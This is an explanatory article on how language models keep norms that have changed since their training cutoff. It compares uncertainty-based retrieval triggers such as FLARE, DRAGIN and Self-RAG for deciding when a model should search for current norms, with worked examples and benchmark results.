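# Getting language models to look up norms that have changed since their training

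## Norms, training cutoffs and retrieval

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of training text. A norm is a standard of what is right, proper or accepted in a group. Some norms are written down, like a clinical guideline, a newspaper's style rule or a workplace limit on exposure to a chemical. Others exist only as shared attitudes and expectations, like the current view of what a manager may ask in a job interview. Many requests to language models are normative questions, meaning that a good answer depends on a norm, whether or not the request mentions it. For example, people who want help wording a wedding invitation rarely ask about etiquette, but bad etiquette would spoil the invitation.

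Norms keep changing after developers train a language model, but the model stays the same until they retrain or replace it. Many models can now use a search engine to find current norms, but a person or system still has to decide which requests call for a search. A popular rule is to search when the model's confidence is low, but a model can have high confidence in a convention that people have since dropped.

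### How norms get into a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model picks up norms from this text rather than from explicit rules. Advice columns, court judgments, textbooks and forum arguments all contain ideas about how people ought to behave. Stored knowledge is what the model can later produce from its weights, without looking anything up.

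Models trained only on old text show how closely a model's expectations follow its training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025. The probability fell for events after the 1913 cutoff, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed comparatively flat.

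Norms are harder to test than events like these. One project came closer to doing so with a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers then tuned it to follow instructions with examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to this model or to the modern GPT-5.5 and had them predict whether their assigned model would rate morally contested situations as good, bad or neither. Afterward, people assigned to the pre-1931 model were less inclined than the GPT-5.5 group to see the past as more moral than the present. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the participants, and the two models differ in size as well as in the age of their training text. Yakura and colleagues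 also warn that such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

Whose text dominates the training data also matters. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, summarised a section of an Australian firearms law. The law put collective safety above individual entitlement, but the summary recast it in terms of the American gun rights debate. This is only one example from an old model, but it is telling because the correct norm was in the model's input.

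After pretraining, developers shape the model into an assistant through post-training. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes post-training its Claude models to act in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Another common method has people compare pairs of answers and trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that these preferences are fixed once collected, so the deployed model relies on a static snapshot of them. Both the text a model learned from and the judgments used in its post-training can therefore leave it with an outdated picture of norms.

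### Where the picture stops

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses the term temporal bias for one consequence, which is that a model trained on a fixed snapshot can keep reproducing gender-role stereotypes that were common in its data but have since become inappropriate.

A model's training data is already somewhat old when the model is released. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a cutoff for training data from a cutoff for reliable knowledge. For Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for both. The same page says Anthropic will not retire the model before June 2027, by which time its stored norms will be more than sixteen months old.

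The stated date is also only a rough guide. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. For some older models, perplexity was lowest at the stated date. For the RedPajama models, it was lowest on versions from 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. When they searched the training data, they found two causes. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss near-copies, so old versions of a page accumulate alongside the new one.

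In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) dispute how well this method dates a model. They had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and noted the year at which the verb switched from past tense to present or future. Across 13 models, that year differed from the stated cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method, and they treat the larger gap as estimation error. Both results could be right, because a model may place the present close to its cutoff while its wording on most subjects still matches older pages. For norms, the wording is what matters. In the data behind OLMo2, an open model, the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, though the data ran to 2023. A page that mentions 2008 may have been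 written later. Neither team tested norms, but the results fairly plainly imply that if a convention changed two years before the cutoff, the old usage may outnumber the new one many times over in the training text.

Tests of what models can answer give similar results. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that date was September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024. Its answers, scored from 0 to 2, averaged 1.25 for events before the first date, 0.93 for events between the two, and 0.05 for later events. Refusals rose over the same periods, so part of the first drop may reflect trained caution rather than missing data.

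One reason training data is thin for the period just before the cutoff is that other pages have had little time to cite and copy recent material, according to *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026). But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024, four months after the cutoff they measured for the model. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American standards and showed no sign of doubt. The exchange illustrates the problem, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and an American employer might have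 wanted the American standard.

### Why a lag in norms matters

Outdated norms may do more than spoil single answers if people take their cues from the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues explore this possibility in a mathematical model and a computer simulation; they did not observe real users. Each simulated person holds a set of values, and the values that would serve best in the surrounding society drift over time. The person moves toward society's values at a rate *w*. Meanwhile the assistant pulls the person, with strength *α*, toward its own picture of what the person values, and it updates that picture at a rate *λ*. If society drifts at a steady speed *v*, the person ends up trailing it by a distance of

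$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

Without the assistant's pull, a person's lag is *v*/*w*, which is 0.04 at the paper's default settings (*α* = *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002). The pull doubles the lag to 0.08. An assistant that updates five times more slowly raises it to 0.24, so in this model slower assistants keep their users closer to older values.

In this model, the assistant's picture of its user changes slowly, which is different from having a training cutoff. An extension of the model is closer to the cutoff case because it adds a fixed set of developer-defined values, which have a lasting influence on every user. The model also assumes that society drifts in a direction worth following. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail, for example when human rights protections erode, and that older values might then be a useful anchor. This objection is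 weaker against looking norms up, because a language model can look up what people now accept and still leave open whether to follow it.

### Retrieval and its trigger

Developers could keep training a model on new text, but Pęzik and colleagues describe this as impractical for large models and risky, because new training can damage what the model learned before. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reviews research which found that continued pretraining recovers only part of the performance models lose on newer text, and that making models larger does not by itself fix the problem.

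Retrieval leaves the weights alone. It means fetching documents, by web search or from a collection, and putting them in the model's input before it answers. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. **Query.** The system turns the request into search terms. For the lead question these might be "blood lead limit workers EU".
2. **Fetch.** A search tool returns documents that match. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of systems that search and write reports, distinguish tools that match words, tools that match meaning, and commercial web search, which gives access to current material.
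3. **Insert.** The system places the most useful passages in the model's input, next to the request.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its reply from the request and the passages together.

Each step can fail when a model looks up a norm. The query may leave out the country, the search may return an old page, and the model may answer from its stored knowledge even when given the right passage, as GPT-3 did with the firearms law.

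Always-on retrieval fetches documents for every request, while adaptive retrieval fetches them only when a rule or signal, called a trigger, calls for a search. The trigger may depend on the model's uncertainty, the kind of question or the date, or the model may make the decision itself. Shi and colleagues give two reasons for searching selectively: each search adds computation, and poor or irrelevant documents can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered well.

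Adaptive retrieval aims to search only when the model lacks sufficient knowledge. This suits questions about an obscure river or a minor official, but it suits questions about a changed norm less well, because the model often already has an answer that used to be correct.

### Measuring confidence

Many triggers depend on a measure of the model's confidence. The simplest measure is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, that probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An uncertainty trigger starts a search when confidence falls below a threshold, so this answer would trigger a search if the threshold were 0.8. Other methods use agreement among repeated answers, the model's internal states or the confidence it expresses in words.

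Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* and the result is in bits. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives about 0.08. Entropy in this form concerns words and not meanings. A model that divides its probability between "doctor" and "physician" has high entropy at that point, though nothing of substance hangs on the choice.

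Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, it is well calibrated if about 80 are right and overconfident if only 60 are. Shi and colleagues report that models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended writing their probabilities still don't match how often they are right. Norms matter a great deal in requests for advice or drafts, which are mostly open-ended.

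A trigger also has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and researchers often score this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every right one. For example, if two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

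Good calibration does not guarantee a good AUROC. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding when to search. Both measures also require an answer key, and an answer key for norms is valid only as of a certain date.

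## What it means for a norm to change without the model noticing

In May 2026, polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that affects about one woman in eight, was renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS). According to the Endocrine Society's *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome* (2026), 56 patient and professional organisations took part in the change, because the old name wrongly suggested that the condition centred on ovarian cysts and had contributed to missed diagnoses. This was about four months after Claude Fable 5's training cutoff. Someone who asks such a model for a leaflet about PCOS gives no hint that the name has changed, and the model has little reason to doubt a name used in decades of medical writing.

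This is an example of silent norm drift, in which a norm changes in a way that alters the right answer, but nothing in the request or the model's confidence indicates the change.

### A more exact definition

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, offer a formal test of whether a change matters for a question. They write *A*(*q*; *K*) for the set of valid answers to a question *q* when the state of the world is *K*. It is a set because many questions have several good answers. A change matters for *q* when

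$$A(q; K_{\text{old}}) \neq A(q; K_{\text{new}})$$

One example is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. A good five-day itinerary for the region could have included the museum before it closed but can't now, so the closure matters even for a request that never mentions the museum.

Phukan and colleagues had changes of fact in mind. For norms, *K* can stand for the norms of a particular group at a particular date. A change is then a case of silent norm drift, for a given request and a given model, if it meets three conditions:

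1. **Different answers.** The set of acceptable answers now differs from the set at the training cutoff.
2. **No sign in the request.** The user does not mention the change, ask whether there has been one, or ask for whatever is current or latest.
3. **No drop in confidence.** The model is about as confident as it is on similar requests where the norm has stayed the same.

The comparison with similar requests is needed because a model's weights stay fixed after training, so the same input produces the same confidence before and after a norm changes. Any doubt must come from something already in the training data. The work behind the PMOS name took 14 years and drew more than 22,000 survey responses, so a model may well have learned that some doctors and patients disliked the old name. If that makes it less sure of "PCOS" than of other medical names, the change isn't entirely silent for that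 model.

Drift does no harm when a new answer becomes acceptable and the old one remains so. The harmful case is stale recall, where the model gives an answer that was acceptable at the cutoff but no longer is. The day an answer stops being acceptable is clear with a museum, but with a norm it can be a matter of judgment. For example, the new name for PCOS has a three-year transition period, and the international guideline will adopt it fully only in 2028. A leaflet written today should probably give both names, but it is hard to say when a leaflet with only the old name becomes wrong.

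### Four problems that look similar

A model may be wrong about a norm because it never learned it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' responses with human answers from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, and the weakness named in its title is unrelated to the passage of time. To distinguish this problem from a norm that has changed since training, one can check whether the model's answer would have been right at the training cutoff. A search could help in both cases, but a model is more likely to be unsure of a norm it never learned than of one that has changed.

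A question can be ambiguous even when no norm has changed. How to address a formal letter to a married couple depends on the country and the couple, and it already did at the training cutoff. The model should ask the user which country they mean, but asking won't reveal any change in the etiquette since the cutoff.

People can also disagree about a norm that isn't changing. Suppose half of a country thinks guests should take off their shoes at the door, and the split was the same five years ago. A good answer describes the disagreement, and the same answer would have been good back then. Disputes and ambiguity may both lead a model to spread its probability over several answers, so an uncertainty trigger can fire often on normative questions without detecting any change.

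Drift is hardest to distinguish from the problem of a norm that changed before the cutoff, when older text still outweighs newer text in the training data. Tan, Rahman and Tan (2026), in *From Codebases to LLMs*, studied a case from software. In 2020, GitHub, a site that hosts code, stopped using "master" as the default name for the main version of new projects. The Linux Foundation and several companies also started an initiative to replace terms such as "master/slave" and "whitelist/blacklist". Tan and colleagues scanned 461 of the foundation's code repositories and found that 62.7 percent still had at least one of the highest-priority terms in the names used in the code. In 169 repositories that dated from 2018 or earlier, the terms became about 47 percent less frequent, with nearly all of the decline in 2020 and 2021.

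They then hid the old term in 18 pieces of code and had four models from 2026 guess the missing word, with three guesses each. Four of the 18 used "abort", which has no accepted replacement, as a check on the method. For the other 14, the published percentages imply that each model's first guess was the old term in one to five cases, and that its three guesses included the old term in seven to eleven. This is weak evidence that the models would use old terms in new code, because the old term was the correct answer. But the models also often guessed the newer alternatives, so their stored knowledge includes both vocabularies. A reminder to use inclusive terms might therefore be enough to get them to follow the new norm. A reminder like this wouldn't work for a norm that changed after the training cutoff, because the model's stored knowledge doesn't include the new norm.

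### Changes by decree

Some norms change by official decision, as when a medical society renames a condition, a committee revises a guideline, or a newspaper changes a rule in its style guide. Such a decision usually produces a dated document, which often gives both the old rule and the new one. This is close to ideal for retrieval, because even a search for the old term is likely to find the announcement.

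How fast people follow a decree is a separate matter. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) traced 2,541 changes of spelling and wording through English and Spanish books from 1800 to 2008 in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*. The Royal Spanish Academy, which has official authority over Spanish, decreed 23 of them. Another 900 were American spellings promoted by dictionaries, which had influence but no official power. The rest spread with little or no push from authorities.

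Their model of these changes is simple. Let *n*ₜ be the share of uses that take the new form in year *t*. A fraction *c* of writers stick to the old form whatever happens. Of the remaining writers, a fraction *γ* follow the authority, while the others copy the old or new form in proportion to how common each is. The share in the next year is then

$$n_{t+1} = (1-c)\,[(1-\gamma)\,n_t + \gamma]$$

The best fit for *γ* was 0.2 for the academy's decrees and 0.02 for the dictionaries. With these values, a decreed spelling goes from 42 percent of uses in the year of the decree to about 80 percent five years later. A dictionary spelling at 50 percent rises only to about 54 percent in five years. Where no authority took a side, *γ* was close to zero and change could take generations. Spanish has two endings for the past subjunctive, *-se* and *-ra*, and the share of *-se* fell from about 80 percent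 to about 20 percent over roughly two centuries.

The academy replaced the spelling *quando* ("when") with *cuando* in 1815, but *quando* still appears in a 1954 collection of documents about events in 1809. Reprints and historical works keep old forms in circulation, so a recent publication date does not guarantee a current norm. Amato and colleagues looked only at changes known to have happened, and people may give up a spelling more easily than a moral conviction. The speeds of these spelling changes are therefore a poor guide to how fast other norms change, but the gap between decreed and undirected change is large enough that it probably isn't limited to spelling.

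Many norms change partly through official decisions and partly through habit. Prominent institutions backed the campaign for inclusive terms in software, yet Tan and colleagues found an explicit commitment to it in only three of the 461 repositories. Most of the decline in the older terms must have come from programmers who changed their habits without a written rule in their own project. Authorities also reverse themselves. The American standards agency NIST withdrew its guidance on inclusive terms, so a search that finds only the original document would be misleading.

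### Gradual shifts in attitude

When no authority announces a change, it is less obvious what has changed. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms gives one answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), she holds that people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold two beliefs about others. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in the group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough people expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't. People differ in how many others they count as "enough".

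On this account, a gradual shift is a change in what people expect of one another, not in what they privately think is right. The encyclopedia mentions a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A survey of personal views can therefore show a large shift while the norm stays the same, at least until people find out what others think.

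The encyclopedia also describes a rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, which gives private attitudes a bigger role. On their account, a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group has attitudes that support it and a significant proportion knows this. On either account, a survey of personal views is not enough to establish that a norm has changed. That also requires evidence of what people believe about each other, which few documents record.

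A norm can collapse quickly because expectations depend on other expectations. Suppose ten colleagues all wear ties to work. One is ready to stop at once, another will stop when one person has, a third when two have, and so on up to the last, who will stop when nine have. Once the first person stops, all the others follow. But if the second person needed to see two people stop instead of one, only the first person would stop, even though the office is otherwise the same.

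*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change in an experiment with 194 people, split into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added a minority of confederates who insisted on a different one. In the five groups where this minority was below 25 percent, on average only 6 percent of the other participants had switched by the end. In the five groups where it was between 25 and 31 percent, most of the other participants switched, even though one of these groups had only one more confederate than a group where the minority failed.

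Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Their participants had money at stake and no attachment to the name, while people often care about real norms and resist giving them up. The switch also came with little warning, and that seems more likely than the 25 percent figure to hold for real norms. Just before the switch, a group that was about to tip looked much like one that was not. In both, a large majority used the old name and a stubborn minority used another. A language model trained on text from that moment would learn the majority convention and that some people reject it, which is also what it would learn about many norms that never change.

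Gradual change is also a problem for retrieval. Someone may have run a survey, or a newspaper columnist may have complained about the new manners. But the only evidence may be a slow change in how people talk, spread over thousands of pages with no mention of a change. Meanwhile, old advice pages stay online with no notice that they are out of date.

### The example of hate speech

The language of hate speech changes in meaning and acceptability, mostly without any formal decision. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in English. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. Reclaimed slurs became less offensive as the groups they once targeted began to use them for themselves. A model that learned the older use of such a word could overlook an insult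 or object to a harmless remark.

To measure the effect, Di Bonaventura and colleagues had 20 language models and moderation tools label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. They scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of the posts it labels hateful that actually are. Most models' scores on hateful posts fell over the period, and the score of GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations, which have more evidence in their training data.

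Most of the fall may be due to hateful posts becoming rarer, which tends to lower F1 on those posts even if a model distinguishes them from harmless ones as well as before. One small model in the test never correctly labelled a post hateful. If it called practically everything harmless, its scores imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and only about 29 percent in 2022. With that change, GPT-4o's F1 would have dropped to about 0.63 even if its detection and false-alarm rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, so changing language would explain little of the fall. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so any remaining fall would come from older text outweighing newer text, not from change after the cutoff.

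In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that kept the meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its label for 9 percent of the sentences, and six of the 20 systems did so for more than 10 percent. This fits the idea that unfamiliar vocabulary causes models to make mistakes, though substituting an older synonym might also have changed some labels.

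Models that ranked high on four standard hate-speech benchmarks, whose test sentences carry no dates, tended to rank slightly lower on the dated posts. The correlations ran from −0.15 to −0.28, and all of their 90 percent confidence intervals included zero. The comparison covered only about 20 systems, so it does not establish that the rankings conflict, but it does mean a good score on an undated benchmark is no evidence that a model keeps up with changing norms.

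### Three invented test cases

None of these experiments isolates a norm that changed after a model's cutoff. The three cases below do, but they are invented, including their details and figures. In each, the model learned the old norm thoroughly, its training data contain no sign of the coming change, and the user writes to it a year after the cutoff.

- **Case A: the direct request.** Six months after the cutoff, a professional body replaced the standard term for a disability and published a dated notice. A user asks, "What is the current term for this disability?" The old term was the only acceptable answer at the cutoff, and the new term is the only one now.
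- **Case B: the leaflet.** The disability and the notice are the same as in case A. A user asks for a one-page leaflet for the families of newly diagnosed children. The leaflet has to name the disability, but the user doesn't ask what to call it.
- **Case C: the party photographs.** A user asks for advice on posting group photographs from a child's birthday party without first asking the other parents. At the cutoff, 60 percent of adults in the user's country found this acceptable. Now 40 percent do, and people have noticed that opinion has turned. Nobody announced anything.

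Case A is not fully silent, because the word "current" is a hint that the answer may have changed. It serves as a comparison, since a trigger that fails here has little chance of working with the leaflet.

Case B meets all three conditions for silent norm drift. The right term is as easy to find as in case A, but something has to prompt the model to search for it. Phukan and colleagues found that AI agents with web search do much worse when a request depends on a change without mentioning it. The mistake is also harder for the user to spot, since a parent reading a fluent and otherwise accurate leaflet has no reason to check the terminology.

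In case C there is no notice to find, and the right answer is less clear-cut. Under Bicchieri's account, 50 percent is not a special threshold, so the norm did not change on the day acceptance fell below half. It counts as changed because people now expect others to ask first. A model with the old norm might reply that most parents won't mind, which was reasonable at the cutoff but is bad advice now. If it instead replies that parents differ and that it is safer to ask, the advice is good at both dates. Whether the drift does any harm therefore depends on how cautious the model's answer is, as well as on whether it searches.

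## How uncertainty-triggered retrieval works

Researchers have based uncertainty triggers on the probabilities of single tokens, agreement among several answers to the same question, the model's internal states, and decisions the model learned to make in training. The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024, and much of the newer work refines or tests them.

### Token probability

FLARE, an early method, checks a model's confidence one sentence at a time. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe a loop with four steps:

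1. **Draft.** The model writes a temporary next sentence without any retrieved documents.
2. **Check.** The system compares the probability of each token in the draft with a threshold, *θ*. If every token reaches *θ*, the draft stands and the model goes on to the next sentence.
3. **Search.** If any token falls below *θ*, the system turns the draft into a query. It either hides the least probable words, so that a wrong guess doesn't steer the search, or has a model write questions that those words would answer.
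4. **Rewrite.** The model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in its input.

A higher *θ* means more searches. Jiang and colleagues used practice questions to choose its value, which was 0.8 for most of their tests and 0.4 for a set of yes/no commonsense questions. Whatever the value of *θ*, FLARE always searches on the user's own words before writing the first sentence of an answer.

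With an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, FLARE got 51.0 percent of 500 two-step factual questions exactly right. The same model got 39.4 percent with a single search at the start and 28.2 percent with no search. A version that searched for every sentence, whatever the model's confidence, got 48.8 percent, so the trigger accounted for only 2.2 points of FLARE's lead. The trigger mattered more on the commonsense questions, where accuracy fell once the system searched for more than half of the sentences. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need detailed answers, neither FLARE nor a single search improved results significantly. Requests for advice or a leaflet are probably closer to ELI5 than to the two-step questions.

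### A worked example

In case A, a user asks for the current term for a disability, and the term has changed since the model's cutoff. FLARE would run its opening search here however confident the model is. The example below omits that search to isolate the trigger, and applies the check to the first sentence with *θ* at 0.8. The probabilities are invented, and each term counts as one token.

| Drafted word | Model torn between two terms | Model sure of the old term |
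|---|---|---|
| The | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| current | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| term | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| [old term] | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The torn model differs slightly from case A because its training data must have contained a dispute between the old term and a rival. It gives the old term a probability of 0.52 and the rival 0.48. Since 0.52 is below the threshold of 0.8, FLARE searches. The query may include the old term, but it should still find the professional body's notice of the change. The model then rewrites the sentence with the notice in its input and gives the new term.

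The model that is confident in the old term gives every token in its draft a probability of at least 0.97, so FLARE keeps the draft and the user gets the old term, even though the notice was just as easy to find. The uncertain model would have searched even if the term had not changed, because its uncertainty came from the old dispute.

FLARE can still catch a changed norm by luck, because it checks every token, including those that don't affect the answer's meaning. An answer could begin with "Today" or "It" as easily as with "The", and if "The" had a probability of 0.6, FLARE would search. This may happen fairly often, since Jiang and colleagues report that FLARE searched for 30 to 60 percent of sentences on average, depending on the task.

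Later methods try to remove such accidents. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, give each token *i* a score that multiplies three quantities:

$$S_i = H_i \cdot a_i \cdot s_i$$

*H*ᵢ is the entropy at token *i*. *a*ᵢ is the largest attention weight the token receives from any later token, a rough measure of how much the rest of the text depends on it. *s*ᵢ is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words. When a token's score exceeds a threshold, DRAGIN cuts the text off at that token and searches, using a query built from the words the model weighted most heavily when it produced the token.

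In the example, the entropy at the term is about 1 bit for the torn model and about 0.19 bits for the sure model, if the remaining 0.03 goes to a single alternative. With an attention weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and about 0.1, so a threshold between them separates the two models just as FLARE did. But this refinement is slightly worse for a changed norm, because an uncertain "The" now scores zero and no longer triggers the lucky search.

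Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that DRAGIN often reacts too late. When they checked 100 of its answers by hand, the model had already written something wrong before the search in about a third of them. Their method watches how entropy changes from word to word, after removing common function words. The first difference is the change between neighbouring words, and the second difference is the change in that change:

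$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i$$

For the torn model, the entropies of "current", "term" and the old term are 0.19, 0.19 and 1.00. The first differences are 0 and 0.81, so the second difference is 0.81. For the sure model, all three entropies are 0.19, so the second difference is 0. The full method averages each second difference with the one before it, giving less weight to outliers, and searches when the result is above or below zero by more than a set threshold. Li and colleagues tuned this threshold on validation questions too.

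The method lowered the share of late searches from 33 to 22 percent. With Llama 2 7B, a small open model, it averaged 0.344 on four question sets, against 0.307 for DRAGIN. It made about 1.3 searches per question across the models tested, compared with 3.3. However, the method has no trend to detect when a model is equally sure of every word.

### Agreement among answers

Semantic entropy, unlike token entropy, ignores differences in wording alone. The system has the model answer a question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates entropy over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If six give the old term for a disability and four give another term, the entropy is about 0.97 bits.

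Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, used semantic entropy to decide when a small Llama 2 model should search. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this beat never searching by 5.9 percent and always searching by 3.3 percent. They call the results preliminary.

Dey and colleagues also propose treating two kinds of uncertainty differently. If a model has seen too little about an obscure football club to name its coach, it should search. For a famous club, it may have seen many coaches' names, including the current one, and the researchers suggest that extra reasoning could pick out the latest. Extra reasoning would not help with a norm that changed after the training cutoff, because the model has not seen the new norm.

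Rowen, a method from 2024, searches when answers to a question are too inconsistent across languages or models. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* describes one version that compares a model's answers in English and Chinese, another that compares answers from different models, and a hybrid of the two. A difference between languages is a plausible sign of error when the question is factual, but it may be correct when the question is about norms, since advice on how to refuse a gift could reasonably differ between English and Chinese. Rowen might therefore search often on questions of etiquette, whether or not the etiquette has changed.

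### Internal states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, as it processes text. These can contain information about its confidence that doesn't appear in its output. SeaKR, also from 2024, estimates the model's uncertainty from these states and searches when the estimate exceeds a threshold. It then keeps the retrieved snippet that most reduces the model's uncertainty.

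This ranking step could be a problem for changed norms even when uncertainty triggers retrieval. A page that repeats the old term would probably leave the model more confident than a notice that uses an unfamiliar new one, so SeaKR might discard the notice and keep the outdated page. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the risk follows from ranking pages by how confident they leave the model.

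### Decisions learned in training

Developers can also train a model to decide for itself whether to search. The standard example is Self-RAG, published in 2024. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) explains that Self-RAG's developers trained a model to produce special tokens, some that request a search and others that assess the passages it returns. The system searches when the model writes a request token, without anyone having to calculate entropy.

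Another approach is to train a separate model to predict whether the main one can answer. *KBM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "knowledge boundary model" that labels each question as known or unknown to the main model, so the system searches only for the unknown ones. In tests on 11 English and Chinese datasets, this substantially reduced the share of questions that needed a search to get the best overall results.

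A judgment about whether the main model can answer a question depends on what that model knew when the judgment was trained or tested, so later updates can make it less reliable. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on additional facts and asked each, before and after, whether it could answer a set of questions. Accuracy rose for all seven, but for six, the yes/no judgments became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Retraining the judgment after the update restored it in every model. A developer who regularly trains new norms into a model would therefore have to retrain its retrieval trigger each time.

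### How well the triggers do at their intended task

In 2025, Moskvoretskii and colleagues published the broadest comparison. They tested 27 general uncertainty measures and eight purpose-built methods, including FLARE, DRAGIN, Rowen and SeaKR, on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used six sets of 500 factual questions, three with questions that need one fact and three with questions that need several. For each measure, they trained simple classifiers on practice questions to decide from its score whether to search. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

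The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best measure" is whichever of the 27 measures did best on that set, and "perfect trigger" is a hypothetical system that always correctly decides whether to search.

| Question set | Never search | Always search | Best measure | Searches per question, best measure | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 0.81 | 60.8 |
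| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 0.96 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 0.28 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 0.98 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.99 | 16.4 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that uncertainty measures consistently beat constant retrieval. The lead over constant retrieval exceeds one standard deviation of the estimate only on TriviaQA. That standard deviation is about 2 percentage points on most datasets and 1 on MuSiQue. Choosing the best of 27 measures after seeing the results also makes the measures look better than they are. On four of the six datasets, the best measure was hardly adaptive because it triggered retrieval for at least 96 percent of questions.

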